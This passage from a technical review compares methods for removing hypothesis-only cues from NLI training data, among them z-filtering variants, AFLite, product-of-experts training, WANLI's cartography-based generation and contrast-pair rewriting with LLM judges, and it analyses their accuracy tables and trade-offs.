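The smaller size explains little of this, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on 92,000 random pairs still scored 70.4%. If the labels in the strictest version are roughly balanced, guessing would score about 33%, so even that version leaves cues in the hypotheses. The last increase in strictness, from BERT's vectors to RoBERTa's, lowered the hypothesis-only score by only one point, but it lowered human accuracy by 2.5 points and RoBERTa's accuracy with both sentences by nearly nine. Most of the added difficulty must therefore come from something other than cues in the hypothesis.

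The vectors represent both sentences, so a pair can be predictable either because of a cue or because the relation between the sentences is obvious. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples along with the spurious ones. Z-filtering can also remove genuinely easy pairs, but only those that have a blocked feature.

The surviving pairs can still make good training data. For a test on HANS, Le Bras and colleagues used a looser threshold that kept 182,000 SNLI pairs. Training on these pairs instead of all of SNLI raised accuracy on the items where the faulty rule gives the wrong answer: from 88.4% to 94.1% for lexical overlap, from 28.2% to 46.3% for subsequence and from 21.7% to 38.5% for constituent. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full corpus on all three. The constituent result had a standard deviation of 15 points across training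 runs.

AFLite also tends to keep mislabelled pairs, because it removes predictable pairs and mislabelled ones are usually hard to predict. This risk is greater with generated data, which contain more wrong labels than SNLI. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, which suggests that doubtful pairs make up a larger share of what remains. However, in a test on artificial two-dimensional data, AFLite removed most of the points whose labels the researchers had deliberately flipped.

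Wu and colleagues present z-filtering as more general than AFLite because it does not depend on a model, though their hypothesis-only feature comes from BERT. The two approaches could be combined by running AFLite on vectors computed from the hypothesis alone. It would then remove pairs whose label is predictable without the premise, including pairs with combinations of cues that no feature list contains, but it would not remove a pair merely because the two sentences are easy to compare.

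## Combining original and generated data, and which step produces the gain

Z-filtering keeps only 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues use generated pairs to make up for those removed, and they compare three ways of combining original and generated pairs. The three differ in how much of SNLI they keep and in the seed dataset used to start the counts for z-filtering.

### Three ways to combine the data

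- **Z-Aug** (Z-Augmentation) keeps the whole original corpus and uses it as the seed dataset. A generated pair gets in only if it has none of the strongest cues for its label. This dilutes the corpus's cues without giving up any human-written pairs.
- **Par-Z** (parallel z-filter) filters the original corpus and the generated pairs separately, each from an empty set, and merges the results. Both parts lose their strongest cues, and neither has to wait for the other.
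- **Seq-Z** (sequential z-filter) filters the original corpus first and uses the result as the seed dataset for filtering the generated pairs. This controls the cues in the combined dataset, not just in each part.

Par-Z lacks that last control. If a word occurs *n*₁ times in one part with a z-statistic of *z*₁, and *n*₂ times in the other with *z*₂, its value in the merged dataset is

*z* = (*z*₁√*n*₁ + *z*₂√*n*₂) / √(*n*₁ + *n*₂)

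A word that is equally common in both parts and has a *z* of 17 in each would reach 17√2, or about 24, after merging. Seq-Z would block the word well before its *z* got that high. If the word is a cue in only one part, merging would lower its *z* to about 12.

| Dataset | SNLI version | MultiNLI version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,367 | 382,702 (probably 392,702) |
| Z-Aug | 1,142,475 | 744,326 |
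| Par-Z | 933,085 | 740,811 |
| Seq-Z | 927,906 | 744,200 |

For SNLI, human-written pairs make up 48% of Z-Aug but only about 14% of Par-Z and Seq-Z. A classifier trained on Par-Z or Seq-Z therefore learns mostly from GPT-2's sentences.

### Accuracy on SNLI and SNLI-hard

Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, on each version of SNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs except in the two product-of-experts rows, which are single runs. It also gives the standard deviation for SNLI-hard. The last column covers the test items that the hypothesis-only fastText classifier got right, which are the ones outside SNLI-hard. Its values are calculated from the other two columns, taking SNLI-hard as 33% of the test set.

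| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard | Other SNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.45 | 80.34 ± 0.46 | 95.4 |
| Z-Aug | 90.67 | 81.78 ± 0.53 | 95.0 |
| Par-Z | 88.11 | 82.81 ± 0.37 | 90.7 |
| Seq-Z | 88.08 | 82.82 ± 0.15 | 90.7 |
| Original SNLI, product of experts | 90.25 | 82.92 | 93.9 |
| Seq-Z, product of experts | 87.65 | 84.48 | 89.2 |

Z-Aug improves the SNLI-hard score by 1.4 points without lowering the SNLI score. Seq-Z improves SNLI-hard by 2.5 points but lowers SNLI by 2.4. Par-Z and Seq-Z perform almost equally, so the extra control over the merged dataset made no visible difference here.

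A classifier that relies on cues should do much better on the rest of the SNLI test set than on SNLI-hard. When Gururangan and colleagues introduced the hard subset in 2018, three leading models scored 21 to 23 points lower on it than on the other items. For BERT-base trained on SNLI the gap is about 15 points, and Seq-Z reduces it to 8. However, about two thirds of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the other items, and the remaining third from higher accuracy on SNLI-hard.

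Some loss on those items is expected, because the cues had been helping there, but part of it may come from the generated text. BERT-base trained on 549,000 generated pairs with confirmed labels, without a final cue filter or any human-written pairs, scored 80.41% on SNLI-hard and 88.59% on SNLI. Compared with BERT-base trained on the original corpus, it scored 1.9 points lower on SNLI and no higher on SNLI-hard. Wrong labels that passed the label filter could explain this, as could differences in style between GPT-2's sentences and the crowd workers'. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using generated text, because the generator had already been trained to avoid cues.

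Z-Aug leaves a gap of 13 points, even though it comes close to balancing the strongest cue. The original hypothesis-only classifier is right on about 80% of SNLI. If it is wrong on nearly all the added pairs, as the filter requires for most of the process, it is right on only about 38% of the combined dataset, not far above chance. But the cues still predict the right label in the human-written half and point to the wrong one in the generated half. A classifier that can recognise GPT-2's style could learn to use the cues only in crowd workers' sentences, which make up the whole test set. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for Seq-Z's larger gain, since Seq-Z also removes the cues from the human-written part.

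### Product of experts on the same test

An alternative that needs no new data is to change how the classifier is trained. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the main classifier together with one that sees only the hypothesis. They kept the hypothesis-only classifier's loss from changing any parameters the two classifiers share, so that the main classifier would not learn the cues from it.

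With BERT, product of experts raised accuracy on SNLI-hard from 80.53% to 82.15% and lowered it on SNLI from 90.53% to 90.11%. Mahabadi and colleagues also tried debiased focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − *b*)², where *b* is the probability that a hypothesis-only model assigns to the correct label. A contradiction containing "nobody" with *b* = 0.90 keeps 1% of its loss, while an entailment with *b* = 0.05 keeps 90%. This method reached 83.01% on SNLI-hard and 89.57% on SNLI.

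Wu and colleagues tuned product of experts further by searching 42 combinations of two settings. They chose a weight of 2 for the hypothesis-only classifier's log probabilities, which squares its probabilities before they are combined with the main classifier's. In the earlier "nobody" example, where the main classifier is undecided, this weight lowers the loss on the contradiction from 0.11 to 0.006 and raises the loss on the entailment from 3.0 to 5.8.

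The tuned version scored 82.92% on SNLI-hard, about the same as Seq-Z, and lost 0.2 points on SNLI instead of 2.4. The 82.92% may be somewhat too high because it comes from one run, and Wu and colleagues may have used SNLI-hard itself to choose the settings, since they list the best ones separately for each evaluation dataset. If runs vary by an ordinary half a point, the best of 42 could be about a point too high by luck. Still, the version that Mahabadi and colleagues tested with BERT is only 0.7 points behind Seq-Z on SNLI-hard and two points ahead on SNLI.

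The small loss of SNLI accuracy may depend on using a strong classifier. With InferSent, a sentence encoder that predates BERT, product of experts raised SNLI-hard accuracy from 68.91% to 73.69% but lowered SNLI accuracy from 84.24% to 80.35%.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a loss of only 0.2 points on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, but its method differs from product of experts. It weights each pair by 1/*c*^1.5, where *c* is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only classifier assigns to any label, right or wrong. An entailment with "nobody" therefore gets the same low weight as a contradiction with "nobody", although product of experts emphasises such counterexamples. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* lists weighting the loss and adding the cue-only model's log probabilities as separate methods.

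The gains from filtered data and product of experts largely add up. Seq-Z alone adds 2.5 points on SNLI-hard, product of experts alone adds 2.6, and the two together add 4.1, for a score of 84.48%. The drop on SNLI also grows, to 2.8 points.

The second gain, 1.7 points from product of experts, suggests that Seq-Z still contains cues. If the labels could not be predicted from its hypotheses alone, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on it would give each label a probability of about one third, and product of experts would have no effect. This evidence is indirect and comes from a single tuned run, but Wu and colleagues report no direct test.

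### Comparing the steps at equal size

The main results don't show which part of the pipeline helps, because the datasets differ in size as well as in how Wu and colleagues made them. Their ablation study includes several comparisons at equal size. Each row below adds or changes one step. The "second training stage" discourages the generator from writing cues.

| Step | Pairs in each set | SNLI-hard before | SNLI-hard after | Change on SNLI-hard | Change on SNLI |
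|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label filter, generated pairs only | 549,000 | 76.05 ± 0.49 | 80.41 ± 0.50 | +4.36 | +13.16 |
| Cue filter, generated pairs only | 549,000 | 80.41 ± 0.50 | 80.67 ± 0.41 | +0.26 | −0.47 |
| Cue filter, generated pairs added to SNLI | 1,142,000 | 81.45 ± 0.52 | 81.78 ± 0.53 | +0.33 | −0.05 |
| Second training stage, generated pairs added to SNLI without a cue filter | 1,142,000 | 80.85 ± 0.27 | 81.45 ± 0.52 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
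| Second training stage, Seq-Z | 549,000 | 82.20 ± 0.23 | 82.35 ± 0.46 | +0.15 | −0.56 |
| Filtered SNLI in place of some filtered generated pairs | 549,000 | 80.67 ± 0.41 | 82.35 ± 0.46 | +1.68 | −0.53 |

The label filter makes by far the largest difference. Increasing the unchecked pairs from 549,000 to 808,000 added only 0.6 points on SNLI-hard, so more data can't replace the filter. Without the filter, the classifier does slightly worse on SNLI as a whole (75.43%) than on SNLI-hard. Adding it raises accuracy on the items outside SNLI-hard from about 75% to about 93%, four times the gain on the hard items. The larger gain would make sense if the filter is more likely to keep pairs whose cues agree with their labels, as the calculation with "nobody" suggested. Better labels might also help more on easy items.

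Filtering the generated pairs for cues as a final step adds about 0.3 points in both comparisons, less than one standard deviation. With five runs per dataset, the standard error of each difference is also about 0.3, so the true effect could be zero. Both comparisons use the retrained generator, which had already learned to avoid many of the cues. Wu and colleagues give no equal-sized comparison for the original generator, whose output contains more for the filter to remove.

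The second training stage adds 0.6 points when no cue filter follows it, but only 0.15 in Seq-Z, which includes the filter. Either step alone seems to provide much of the same benefit as the other. When both are used, the main benefit of the extra training is that the cue filter discards fewer samples.

The last row of the table shows that the two sources work better together. Filtered SNLI alone scores 80.52% on SNLI-hard, and 549,000 filtered generated pairs score 80.67%. Neither is clearly better than the original corpus, which scores 80.34%. Seq-Z, cut to the same 549,000 pairs, reaches 82.35%, a gain of 2.0 points over SNLI. Using all 928,000 of its pairs adds only another 0.5 points.

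The reason the combination works is less clear. Filtered SNLI has mostly reliable labels and sentences in the style of the test set, with their strongest cues removed, but it is less than a quarter of the usual size. The generated pairs supply the missing volume but include no sentences written by crowd workers.

That second problem shows on ordinary SNLI, where filtered SNLI alone scores 84.93%, a loss of 5.5 points. Filtering may discard useful examples along with the cues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned, but the smaller training set must also account for some of the loss. A random sample of 127,000 SNLI pairs would separate the two causes, but the ablation doesn't include one. Such a sample would probably score below 80.34% on SNLI-hard, which would mean that filtering improves the original data for the same number of pairs.

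Another useful comparison would combine filtered SNLI with label-checked pairs that have not been through the cue filter, which Wu and colleagues don't do. If training on that dataset worked as well as training on Seq-Z, the final filtering of generated pairs would be unnecessary. The cue filter would still be needed to choose the SNLI pairs and prepare the generator's second training stage, which appear to be its more valuable uses.

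### Adding generated pairs without a cue filter

Adding unfiltered samples from the original generator did no harm in the ablation by Wu and colleagues, although they warn about such samples. When they added all 3.17 million label-checked samples to SNLI, accuracy rose from 80.34% to 80.82% on SNLI-hard and from 90.45% to 90.83% on SNLI itself.

The warning and the result are compatible, because the added pairs can raise the z-statistics without making the classifier rely much more on the cues. The gap between the hard items and the rest stayed at about 15 points. Zhang and Pavlick, who studied lexical overlap, also found less harm from unfiltered synthetic data than they had expected. But quantity alone didn't help much. A dataset with only 593,000 of the added samples scored 80.85% on SNLI-hard, so the other 2.6 million contributed nothing on that test.

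Samples from the retrained generator are more useful. Adding all 2.03 million of them to SNLI, again without a final cue filter, gave 81.99% on SNLI-hard and 90.85% on SNLI, both about 0.2 points higher than Z-Aug. Anyone who already has the retrained generator can therefore skip the last filter without measurable loss, but will have to train on 2.3 times as many pairs. This may not hold for data from prompted chat models, which contains much stronger cues than SNLI.

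In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) rely on the generator in this way and use no list of features. They first train a deliberately weak model on 2,000 pairs, assuming it will learn mainly cues. The model's confidence in a pair's correct label is that pair's bias score. They sort all pairs by this score into five equal groups and fine-tune GPT-2 large to write a pair for a given group and label.

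They then request pairs from a randomly chosen low-bias group, discard those whose labels a filter doesn't confirm, and add the rest to the pool. They do this for five rounds of 200,000 samples and keep all of the original data. They don't always request the lowest-bias group, because its pairs tended to follow a few patterns, such as a premise that negates the hypothesis with "not".

On MultiNLI, the generated pairs helped much less when Wang and colleagues left out the group markers. Accuracy on HANS was 61.2% with ordinary training, 63.1% with generated pairs but no markers, and 71.7% with the full method. As in the SNLI ablation, steering the generator away from cues contributed more than extra data alone.

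### Which combination suits which aim

The best choice depends on how often the cues will fail in the data the classifier has to handle. On items like those in SNLI-hard, Seq-Z gains 2.5 points over ordinary training, but on the other items it loses about 4.8. It therefore pays off only if about two thirds of the items are of the hard kind, twice their share in the SNLI test set. The same calculation for the other options gives these break-even points:

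| Choice | Compared with | Share of hard items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Aug | Original SNLI | about 21% |
| Product of experts on SNLI | Original SNLI | about 38% |
| Seq-Z | Original SNLI | about 66% |
| Seq-Z with product of experts | Product of experts on SNLI | about 75% |

These shares are rough estimates because they are based on one classifier and one corpus, and items from a different source may not divide clearly into the two groups.

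Z-Aug is the natural choice for data similar to SNLI because it improves results on the hard items without lowering overall accuracy. It also suits any project that needs to keep its human-written examples. Román Jaimes keeps them because training further on synthetic pairs alone could make a classifier lose what it had learned from the original corpus (catastrophic forgetting). In each epoch, or pass through the training data, the classifier therefore trains on the whole synthetic set and an equal number of newly drawn original pairs. The mixture is half original, much like Z-Aug's, but the synthetic set can be far smaller than the corpus.

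For a single classifier that must work without familiar cues, product of experts on the original data is the quicker first step. It reaches about the same accuracy on SNLI-hard as Seq-Z without the day of generator training and 35 hours of sampling, although searching for good settings takes time too. Seq-Z makes more sense as a dataset that many people will reuse, because they can train on it in the usual way. Using Seq-Z with product of experts is the best option when only the hard items matter, for instance in a study of whether a model can work without cues at all.

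Seq-Z may reduce SNLI accuracy more for stronger classifiers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, z-filtered data lowered accuracy from 91.74% to 88.71% for BERT-large and from 92.87% to 88.30% for RoBERTa-large. They don't name the version, but the losses suggest it was Seq-Z or Par-Z. With Wang and colleagues' own data, which include all of SNLI, the losses were 0.5 and 0.2 points. They report no SNLI-hard scores for these classifiers, so it isn't known whether the models gained enough on hard items to offset the losses.

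The ranking also depends on the corpus. On MultiNLI, Wu and colleagues found that Z-Aug did best on the development data, and they combined it, rather than Seq-Z, with product of experts.

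## Choosing the examples that a prompted model imitates or rewrites

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their generator on a whole corpus, so they didn't have to pick examples for it. A prompted model gets only a few examples, or a single pair to rewrite, and the choice strongly affects its output. Researchers have started from pairs on which a classifier's predictions varied during training, from pairs that contain the strongest cues, or from a list of topics with no example pairs. They have checked the labels with crowd workers, with two judge models, or by having one model answer eight times.

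### Imitating ambiguous pairs

The WANLI dataset, from 2022, consists of pairs that GPT-3 wrote in imitation of MultiNLI examples and that crowd workers then labelled. *WANLI* chooses the examples using a method called dataset cartography. A classifier trains on MultiNLI for several epochs, and after each one the researchers record the probability it gives to each pair's assigned label. A pair is easy to learn if this probability stays high, hard to learn if it stays low, and ambiguous if it goes up and down. The labels of hard-to-learn pairs may well be wrong. Pairs that go against a cue take a classifier longer to learn, which could explain why they often look ambiguous in the early epochs.

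The researchers used RoBERTa-large as the classifier and took the most ambiguous 25% of MultiNLI pairs for each label, 98,176 in total. They grouped each of these seed pairs with its four nearest neighbours that had the same label. Distance depends on the vectors that the trained classifier computes for the pairs, and neighbours tend to share a type of reasoning rather than a subject.

In one seed example, the premise is that each part has a 5% chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95% chance of having a defect. In one of its neighbours, the premise is about six American states and the hypothesis is a conclusion about the other 44. In another, the premise recommends every season except summer for visiting a destination, and the hypothesis is that the destination is most crowded in summer. GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant"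 and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied" from these examples.

The prompt lists the five pairs with the seed last and asks for another pair with the same relationship. GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest version of the model, wrote five new pairs for each prompt, at a total cost of $678. About 372,000 of the results had the right format. In more than a fifth of those, the hypothesis repeated the premise. After the researchers removed these and a few other obvious failures, 287,241 pairs remained.

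### Estimated maximum variability

The researchers wanted to keep the new pairs that were themselves ambiguous. They couldn't measure this in the usual way, because the new pairs had no confirmed labels and the classifier had not trained on them. Instead, they ran each new pair through the versions of the classifier saved after each epoch and calculated its estimated maximum variability:

*σ*ᵢ = max over labels *y* of SD{*p*₁(*y* | *x*ᵢ), …, *p*_E(*y* | *x*ᵢ)}

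Here *x*ᵢ is the new pair, *p*ₑ(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is the probability of label *y* after epoch *e*, *E* is the number of epochs, and SD is the standard deviation. Taking the maximum over the labels means that a pair counts as ambiguous if the classifier's probability for any one of them is unstable. In this invented example, the classifier trains for five epochs:

| Epoch | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
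|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The estimated maximum variability is 0.19. It would be about 0.01 for a pair whose probability of entailment only rises from 0.96 to 0.99. The filter keeps the half of the pairs with the highest values, with equal numbers for each intended label.

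To test the estimate, the researchers held out 3,928 MultiNLI pairs and trained a classifier on the rest. They then compared the estimated variability of the held-out pairs with their actual variability in a classifier that had trained on them. The correlation was 0.53, which they call high, although the estimate explains only about 28% of the differences in actual variability.

### Keeping uncertain pairs or confident ones

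The variability filter looks like the reverse of the one Wu and colleagues use, which keeps a pair only if a classifier gives the intended label a probability above 0.95. Their filter would reject the pair in the table, which ends at 0.50 for entailment, and keep the pair that stays between 0.96 and 0.99. The variability filter would probably keep the first pair and reject the second.

The two filters can still select the same pair. If the probability of entailment rises from 0.30 through 0.60, 0.85 and 0.96 to 0.98, the pair has a variability of 0.26 and also passes the 0.95 threshold. One would expect this pattern when a pair goes against a cue but the classifier eventually labels it correctly. Both filters would discard an entailment pair containing "nobody" if the classifier had called it a contradiction with 97% confidence after every epoch. The variability filter therefore finds counterexamples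 to a cue only where the cue does not keep the classifier highly confident in the wrong label throughout training.

The main difference is how the labels are decided. Wu and colleagues use the classifier's confidence as evidence that a label is right, so they have to discard pairs with low confidence. *WANLI* can keep such pairs because people label every pair afterwards.

*SEA-NLI*, a 2026 dataset for testing models rather than training them, depends even more on people because it keeps only pairs whose intended labels two classifiers both fail to predict. Like AFLite, this filter tends to keep mislabelled pairs. Suppose that 1 pair in 100 is mislabelled and 6 in 100 pass the filter. If both classifiers predict the true label of the mislabelled pair, it passes, and about 17% of the pairs kept are mislabelled. Native speakers from eight countries reviewed the pairs and changed 8.89% of the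 labels.

One could also ask the language model for ambiguous examples directly. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compares prompts that do and don't ask for them, in sentiment, emotion, part-of-speech tagging and parsing, but not in NLI. One prompt only describes the task, one adds two random human-written examples, one adds easy, hard and ambiguous examples, and one also tells the model to write ambiguous ones. The paper then trains a classifier or parser on the generated data, which lets it measure variability directly instead of estimating it as *WANLI* does. The same design would suit NLI, though someone would still have to check the labels.

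### Labels from crowd workers

For WANLI, two crowd workers reviewed each of 118,724 generated pairs without seeing the intended label. Each worker could label the pair as it was, revise it and then label it, or discard it. At 12 cents per review, this cost about $28,500, some 40 times as much as generating the pairs.

The workers' labels often differed from the intended ones. The researchers had prompted GPT-3 for equal numbers of each label, but only 15% of the final pairs are contradictions. If the pairs under review were still evenly split, the workers must have discarded or relabelled more than half of the intended contradictions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 has difficulty generating contradictions because it was trained on mostly coherent text, in which a sentence seldom contradicts the one before it.

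The researchers limited revisions because workers who rewrote pairs freely in pilot tests often brought back the familiar cues. They used a revision only if both workers had made one, which left 3.54% of the final pairs revised. When the two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. A more careful choice may not have helped much, since two of the researchers labelled 80 of these disputed pairs themselves and agreed only 49% of the time. In one pair, the premise reports that violent crime has dropped "by almost half", and the hypothesis denies that it has dropped by half. Whether that is a contradiction depends on how one reads "almost".

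The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, with 102,885 for training and 5,000 for testing.

### What training on WANLI achieves

The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI and on several versions of MultiNLI. The table gives percent accuracy on HANS, Adversarial NLI and MultiNLI's matched development set. Adversarial NLI contains items people wrote to make existing classifiers fail.

| Training set | Pairs | HANS | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
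|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.08 | 32.37 | 90.30 |
| Random MultiNLI pairs | 103,000 | 71.15 | 28.99 | – |
| Most ambiguous MultiNLI pairs | 103,000 | 74.93 | 32.68 | – |
| MultiNLI after AFLite | 103,000 | 73.73 | 33.12 | – |
| MultiNLI with Z-Aug | about 750,000 | 80.52 | 33.37 | – |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.00 | 36.78 | 89.90 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.28 | 41.12 | 80.17 |

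Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raises accuracy by 11 points on HANS and 9 on Adversarial NLI, with about a quarter as many pairs. It also raises accuracy on the six other outside test sets the researchers tried. The Adversarial NLI score is still low at 41%, since guessing would get about 33%, roughly what training on MultiNLI achieves.

WANLI also used RoBERTa-large to select the seed examples and filter the new pairs, so the dataset might have suited that model in particular. But T5-base, which was not used to build the dataset, gained 10 points on HANS and 8 on Adversarial NLI.

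Choosing ambiguous pairs explains only part of the gain. When the training sets are the same size, the most ambiguous MultiNLI pairs beat a random sample by 4 points on HANS, and WANLI beats them by another 14. Those 14 points could come from GPT-3's new sentences, the groups of neighbours, the variability filter or the workers' labels. The researchers could not separate these factors because each variant would have needed a new human-labelled dataset.

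Training on WANLI alone lowers the score on MultiNLI's development set by 10 points. Adding WANLI to MultiNLI avoids nearly all of that loss but keeps only about a third of the gain on HANS. A model may still learn the original corpus's cues when that corpus makes up most of the training data. Similarly, Z-Aug left a larger gap than Seq-Z between scores on hard SNLI items and on the rest.

### The cues that WANLI still contains

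To look for cues in WANLI, the researchers balanced its labels and trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size and about 33% for guessing. Measured by the margin over guessing, WANLI has roughly half as much hypothesis-only bias as MultiNLI.

In WANLI, the premise alone also gives clues to the label. fastText scored 42.9% when given only the premises. MultiNLI doesn't have this cue because each of its premises appears with all three labels. For WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every pair, and its prompts used different examples and a slightly different template for each label, so the premises can differ between labels. Researchers who let a model write the premises should therefore test a premise-only classifier as well as a hypothesis-only one.

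Some single words still occur with a particular label more often than chance would explain. These include "not" and "no", as in MultiNLI, but most of the others differ from MultiNLI's. Among them are "second" and "was", which have no obvious connection to any label and would not have appeared on a list of crowd workers' habits.

The similarity between premise and hypothesis is a weaker cue to the label in WANLI than in MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, entailed hypotheses are closest in meaning to their premises, followed by neutral ones and then contradictions. In WANLI, entailed hypotheses are still the closest, but neutral ones and contradictions are almost equally close. This could be one reason for the gain on HANS, where a hypothesis can share all its words with the premise and still not follow from it.

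### Replacing people with a classifier's probabilities

Human labels are the expensive part of this method, but leaving them out can lower accuracy, as an experiment with another GPT-3 dataset shows. For *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) had GPT-3 write 47,955 pairs in the style of four MultiNLI genres, such as popular magazine articles, using prompts that described the genres but included no examples from them. They added the pairs to SNLI and trained TinyBERT, a very small classifier. When they used the labels GPT-3 was prompted to write for, accuracy on MultiNLI matched fell from 54.2% to 45.6%.

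They then discarded the intended labels and trained TinyBERT to reproduce the probabilities that a larger BERT classifier assigned to the same pairs. Accuracy rose to 57.2%, from 55.8% with the same training but without the generated pairs. A doubtful pair harms training less because the larger classifier can assign it probabilities such as 50% entailment and 45% neutral instead of a single label.

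However, the larger classifier learned the task from SNLI, so it presumably passed on SNLI's cues too. Adding the generated pairs raised accuracy on SNLI-hard by only 0.2 points. Training a model to reproduce a classifier's probabilities can repair unreliable labels, but it is as circular as using a confidence threshold when the aim is to remove cues.

### Editing the premise around a fixed hypothesis

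Román Jaimes has gpt-5-mini rewrite the existing SNLI pairs that contain the strongest cues, instead of generating new pairs. Each chosen pair contains one of the 20 bigrams ranked highest by LF-LMI, which favours phrases that nearly always occur with one label. The model receives the premise, the hypothesis and a new target label. It must make the pair fit the new label by changing as few words of the premise as possible, and it must leave the hypothesis unchanged. The original and the rewrite form a contrast pair, two examples that differ by a small edit and have different labels.

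In one SNLI seed pair, a premise about two boys on a trampoline entails the hypothesis "The boys are outside." gpt-5-mini rewrote the premise to put the trampoline inside, which made the pair a contradiction. In a neutral pair with the hypothesis "A tall human standing", it described the man in the premise as tall, which made the pair an entailment.

Changing the premise keeps the cue but pairs it with a second label. "Nobody is" occurs only in contradictions in SNLI, but half of its occurrences in the contrast pairs are entailments. The method produces the examples that Wu and colleagues had to find among millions of random samples. However, it covers only the selected bigrams and leaves other cues unchanged.

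The new proportions are not fully balanced either. The rewrites turn contradictions into entailments and vice versa, and split neutral pairs between the two, so no pair becomes neutral. As a result, none of the contrast pairs with "nobody is" are neutral. Half of the pairs with "tall human" are still neutral, although neutral pairs make up only a sixth of the set. Under the competency assumption, each label should have a third of each phrase's occurrences. Asking for two rewrites of each seed, one for each of the other labels, would achieve this.

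### Two judge models, one of them the writer

Román Jaimes checks the rewrites with two judge models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and keeps a pair only if both confirm that the new premise is a small edit of the old one, that it sounds natural and that the target label is correct. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites failed or how often a person agreed with the judges.

Requiring two approvals works best when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of the rewrites have a wrong label and that each judge wrongly approves 30% of those. If their errors are independent, both approve 9% of the wrong rewrites, and about 1% of the accepted pairs are mislabelled. But gpt-5-mini is judging its own rewrites, and it may repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake. If it approves 90% of the wrong ones and the other judge still approves 30%, both approve 27%,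 and about 3% of the accepted pairs are mislabelled. A third model would therefore be a better judge than gpt-5-mini.

The judges' instructions are another source of error. The judges must treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it leaves out does not exist. SNLI's workers only had to assume that both sentences described the same photo. If the premise mentions a girl posing by a post, a worker would probably call "the girl is with her dog" neutral, because the caption may have left out the dog, but the judges would have to call it a contradiction. Since both models have the same instructions, requiring a unanimous vote does not prevent such errors.

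### Mixing in original pairs

Román Jaimes took an ELECTRA-Small classifier already trained on SNLI and trained it for three more epochs at a fiftieth of the earlier learning rate. One version used only the contrast pairs, 14,631 originals and their 14,631 rewrites. The other also included 29,262 newly drawn SNLI pairs in each epoch.

The test set has 468 contrast pairs made from SNLI's validation data. The main measure, consistency, is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both examples correctly.

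| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on contrast examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on contrast pairs | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Further training on contrast pairs and SNLI | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

With the mixture, the classifier became as consistent as it did without it, and it lost only 1.0 point on SNLI instead of 5.3.

Román Jaimes attributes the larger loss to catastrophic forgetting, but label imbalance could also be responsible. Only about 17% of the contrast examples are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI, so a classifier trained on them alone may learn to choose neutral too rarely. Mixing in SNLI raises the share to 25%. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each label, which would show whether the losses are mainly on neutral pairs.

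Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy and is well suited to detecting reliance on cues in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only classifier must give both examples in a pair the same answer, so its consistency is always zero. Its accuracy can be at most 50%, and the one Román Jaimes tested scored 49.3%. The ordinary classifier seems to fail in a similar way. Its roughly 172 errors were spread over about 171 pairs, so it almost never got both examples in a pair wrong, as we would expect if it often gave the same answer for both premises.

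The classifier got about 82 more of the 468 pairs entirely right, an increase from 63.5% to 81.0%. That is too many to be chance, but the test pairs come from the same writer, prompts and judges as the training pairs. The classifier may have learned to compare the sentences more carefully. It may also have learned to recognise gpt-5-mini's edits, which often add a word such as "alone" or "inside", and to choose a label other than the one the cue suggests. Testing it on contrast pairs written by people would help to separate these explanations.

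### Topics instead of examples

Both methods so far require training on tens of thousands of pairs. Companies that offer fine-tuning for closed models charge by the amount of data and do not let customers change the training objective. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, on which Stacey and Rei also worked, therefore keeps the training set at 10,000 SNLI pairs. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these pairs costs about $5, and adding the 593,000 generated pairs from Z-Aug would raise this to about $300.

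The researchers removed 1,500 random pairs from the 10,000, 500 for each label, and replaced them with the same number of other pairs. Most of the generated replacements came from the model they were about to fine-tune. It saw no premises or hypotheses to imitate, only 51 topics, such as a review of a book, orders on a submarine or a joke. The researchers varied how much the prompt asked for:

- **Short and simple:** a premise of one sentence and a hypothesis.
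- **Long and simple:** a premise of four sentences and a hypothesis.
- **Long and complex:** a premise of four sentences, with instructions that mostly tie the hypothesis to two of them. For a contradiction, for instance, the hypothesis may have to contradict one sentence while mentioning something related to another.

To check the labels, the researchers had the model classify each pair eight times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and kept the pair only if all eight answers agreed. This removes pairs the model is unsure about, but unlike a vote between different models, it doesn't catch errors the model makes every time.

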